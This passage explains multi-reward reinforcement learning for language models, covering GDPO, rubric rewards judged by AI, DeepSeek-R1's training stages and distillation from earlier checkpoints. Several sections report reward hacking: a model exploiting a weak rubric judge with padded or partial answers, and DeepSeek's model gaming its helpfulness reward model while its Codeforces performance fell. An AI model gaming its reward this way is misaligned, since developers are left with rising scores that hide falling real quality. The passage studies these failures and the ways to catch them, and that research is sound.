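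A new reward term also needs to vary between rollouts. In a pilot evaluation for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the security checker found nothing wrong with any program, so every program got the full security score. A constant score drops out of GRPO's advantage and so provides no training signal.

### Normalising each reward separately

When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them before comparing rollouts, which loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one rollout gets neither reward, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other gets one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between their total rewards.

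GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward first and then adds:

Aᵢ = w₁ · (r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + w₂ · (r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂)

Here r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are rollout i's two rewards, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. In the example, the advantages are now −2 and +2 when a rollout satisfies both rewards. (Liu and colleagues define the standard deviation slightly differently and get 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.) A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as a trainer adds more rewards.

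Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. They tried both algorithms, with and without a gate on the length reward.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
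| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence on its own. But with the gate, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five problem sets and had fewer overlong responses on each. Lowering the weight of the length reward was less reliable. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit.

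Normalising each reward separately recovers lost information but doesn't change which reward is easier to earn. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, MO-GRPO, with their 200-token limit, and the model again ended up giving nine-token guesses. Liu and colleagues' limit was 20 times higher, which may be why their models kept reasoning.

Their coding experiment shows a more ordinary new loss. They added a third reward for programs that run without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0% on one problem set and from 13.2% to 2.5% on another. But the share of tests passed fell on all four problem sets, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points.

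Other methods adjust the balance between rewards during training. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that are rarely active and reports faster learning than GDPO, with similar final scores. *GD²PO* (2026) drops rollouts whose rewards pull strongly in opposite directions. This makes the updates more consistent, but it also drops rollouts such as a working program with a security hole, so the model doesn't learn from that mistake.

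*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts weight during training toward rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. When accuracy, format and length rewards were instead summed with fixed equal weights, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five training steps while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9% accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adaptive ones. Its format score was lower with adaptive weights, at 70.2 compared with 94.4 under fixed ones. For most uses the gain in accuracy matters more than the lower format score, but a program that has to read the model's output might fail on the badly formatted responses.

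### Rubrics for what no program can check

No program can reliably check whether an explanation is clear or a function's name makes sense. A rubric divides such a quality into weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and an AI judge decides which ones a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a correct answer as the only criterion. Rubrics can also supplement a verifiable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

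Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' decisions. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

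The judge's mistakes followed patterns. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge passed a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's usual dose and its daily maximum, the judge might pass a response that gives only the usual dose. Splitting the criterion in two would probably prevent this. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept improving.

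A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the strong judge, leading models ranked the trained model above the original when they graded with the rubric, but below it when they graded without the rubric. Responses had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so the reward never deducted points for padding or false claims.

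Negative criteria would help, but they bring back the problem with addition. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric formula awards points for avoiding a fault. If two desirable features have weights of 5 and 3 and a false claim has a weight of −2, an empty response scores 2 out of 10 because it contains no false claim. Awarding points for avoided faults only when the response answers the question would fix this.

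### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

DeepSeek used nearly every kind of repair on the way from R1-Zero to R1, and published scores for the models in between.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base model | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 |
| Dev1 | fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 |
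| Dev2 | reinforcement learning on Dev1, with a language reward | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 |
| Dev3 | fine-tuned the base model again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on Dev3, with preference rewards | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 |

CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition for high school students.

After the first repair, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on instruction-following but 19 points lower on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lower reasoning scores to the small number of examples. The order of training also explains much of the gap. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME, so Dev1 had never been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. It lacked skills it hadn't yet learned, rather than ones the examples had destroyed. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples brought its AIME score most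 of the way to R1-Zero's, and reinforcement learning then added another 15 points.

For Dev3, DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of the base model on solutions filtered from the reinforcement-trained model's output, which passed on the reasoning without the untidy traces. DeepSeek also added about 200,000 examples of other work, including writing and software engineering. The score on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, rose from 25.6 to 44.8, but the score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test, fell from 91.9 to 86.4. The last training stage brought C-Eval back to 91.8.

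That stage mixed reasoning problems with general instructions and added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The biggest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 62.1 to 87.6. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, and DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness reward model on an AI model's preferences, so the judge and the reward model may give high scores to some of the same qualities. Scores on IF-Eval, where programs can check the answers, rose by only 5.2 points.

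Several things changed at every stage, including the starting weights, examples, prompts and rewards, so these scores don't isolate the effect of any one change. R1 also did not recover on every benchmark, remaining nine points below R1-Zero on CNMO and four below on GPQA. The repairs may have caused these gaps, but R1 also had less training. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, not counting the work of preparing examples.

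### A preference reward that went wrong

DeepSeek also found that its helpfulness reward could be gamed. During training with this reward, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. The model was learning to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, including those it scored highly by mistake.

DeepSeek responded by limiting the general instructions and preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The finished model's Codeforces rating was 2,029, up from 1,746 for Dev3, so the final stage as a whole did not visibly harm contest programming. But training briefly on a flawed reward only limits how far a model can exploit it. DeepSeek published no comparison of different stopping points, and a model might start exploiting a different reward model in fewer steps.

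The helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, while the safety reward also depended on the reasoning. Penalizing the content of the reasoning may hide a behavior without removing it.

### Recovering skills from earlier checkpoints

Later developers have had the same problem with training in stages. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that optimising for one goal after another can steadily weaken earlier skills. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that some training with verifiable rewards shortens reasoning and can worsen performance in mathematics, and that training on human preferences can weaken instruction-following.

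Both recipes use earlier checkpoints as teachers. The current model writes a response, and a checkpoint that was better at that kind of task gives its own probability for each token. In GLM-5 the advantage of a token is

A = log(teacher's probability / current model's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the current model gives it 0.1, the advantage is about +1.4. Unlike in GRPO, every token gets its own advantage. The training needs no reward for the skill it restores.

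On-policy distillation from multiple teachers doesn't restore everything. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) found that earlier checkpoints solved many tasks that the best checkpoint missed. Using them as teachers improved overall scores in all five areas tested, but performance on some tasks fell. DeepSeek-V4 replaces mixed reinforcement learning with a single stage of this distillation, according to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The paper notes that neither DeepSeek nor the GLM-5 developers compared the new method with the old one.

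### Measuring everything again

The following procedure is a practical way to catch new losses when adding repairs to a model:

1. Before the first repair, choose one test for every quality that matters, including those that seem safe. Keep these tests out of every reward.
2. Decide how large a loss in each quality would be acceptable. This is harder to do honestly after seeing the results.
3. Add one repair at a time. Run a control from the same checkpoint with the same number of steps and without the repair.
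4. During training, plot each reward separately, along with the share of rollouts that earn each combination of rewards. Pause if the total rises while a test outside the reward falls.
5. After training, run every test again and compare the result with the control, the previous checkpoint and the original model. If a test can detect only a three-point loss, four repairs that each cost two points will all seem harmless, but the eight-point loss since the start will be clear.
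6. Read some of the responses that earned the most reward, and some from problems that the previous checkpoint solved and the new one fails.
7. If a loss exceeds its limit, go back to the previous checkpoint and change the repair, or use that checkpoint as a teacher. Then run all the tests again, because the correction is itself a new repair.
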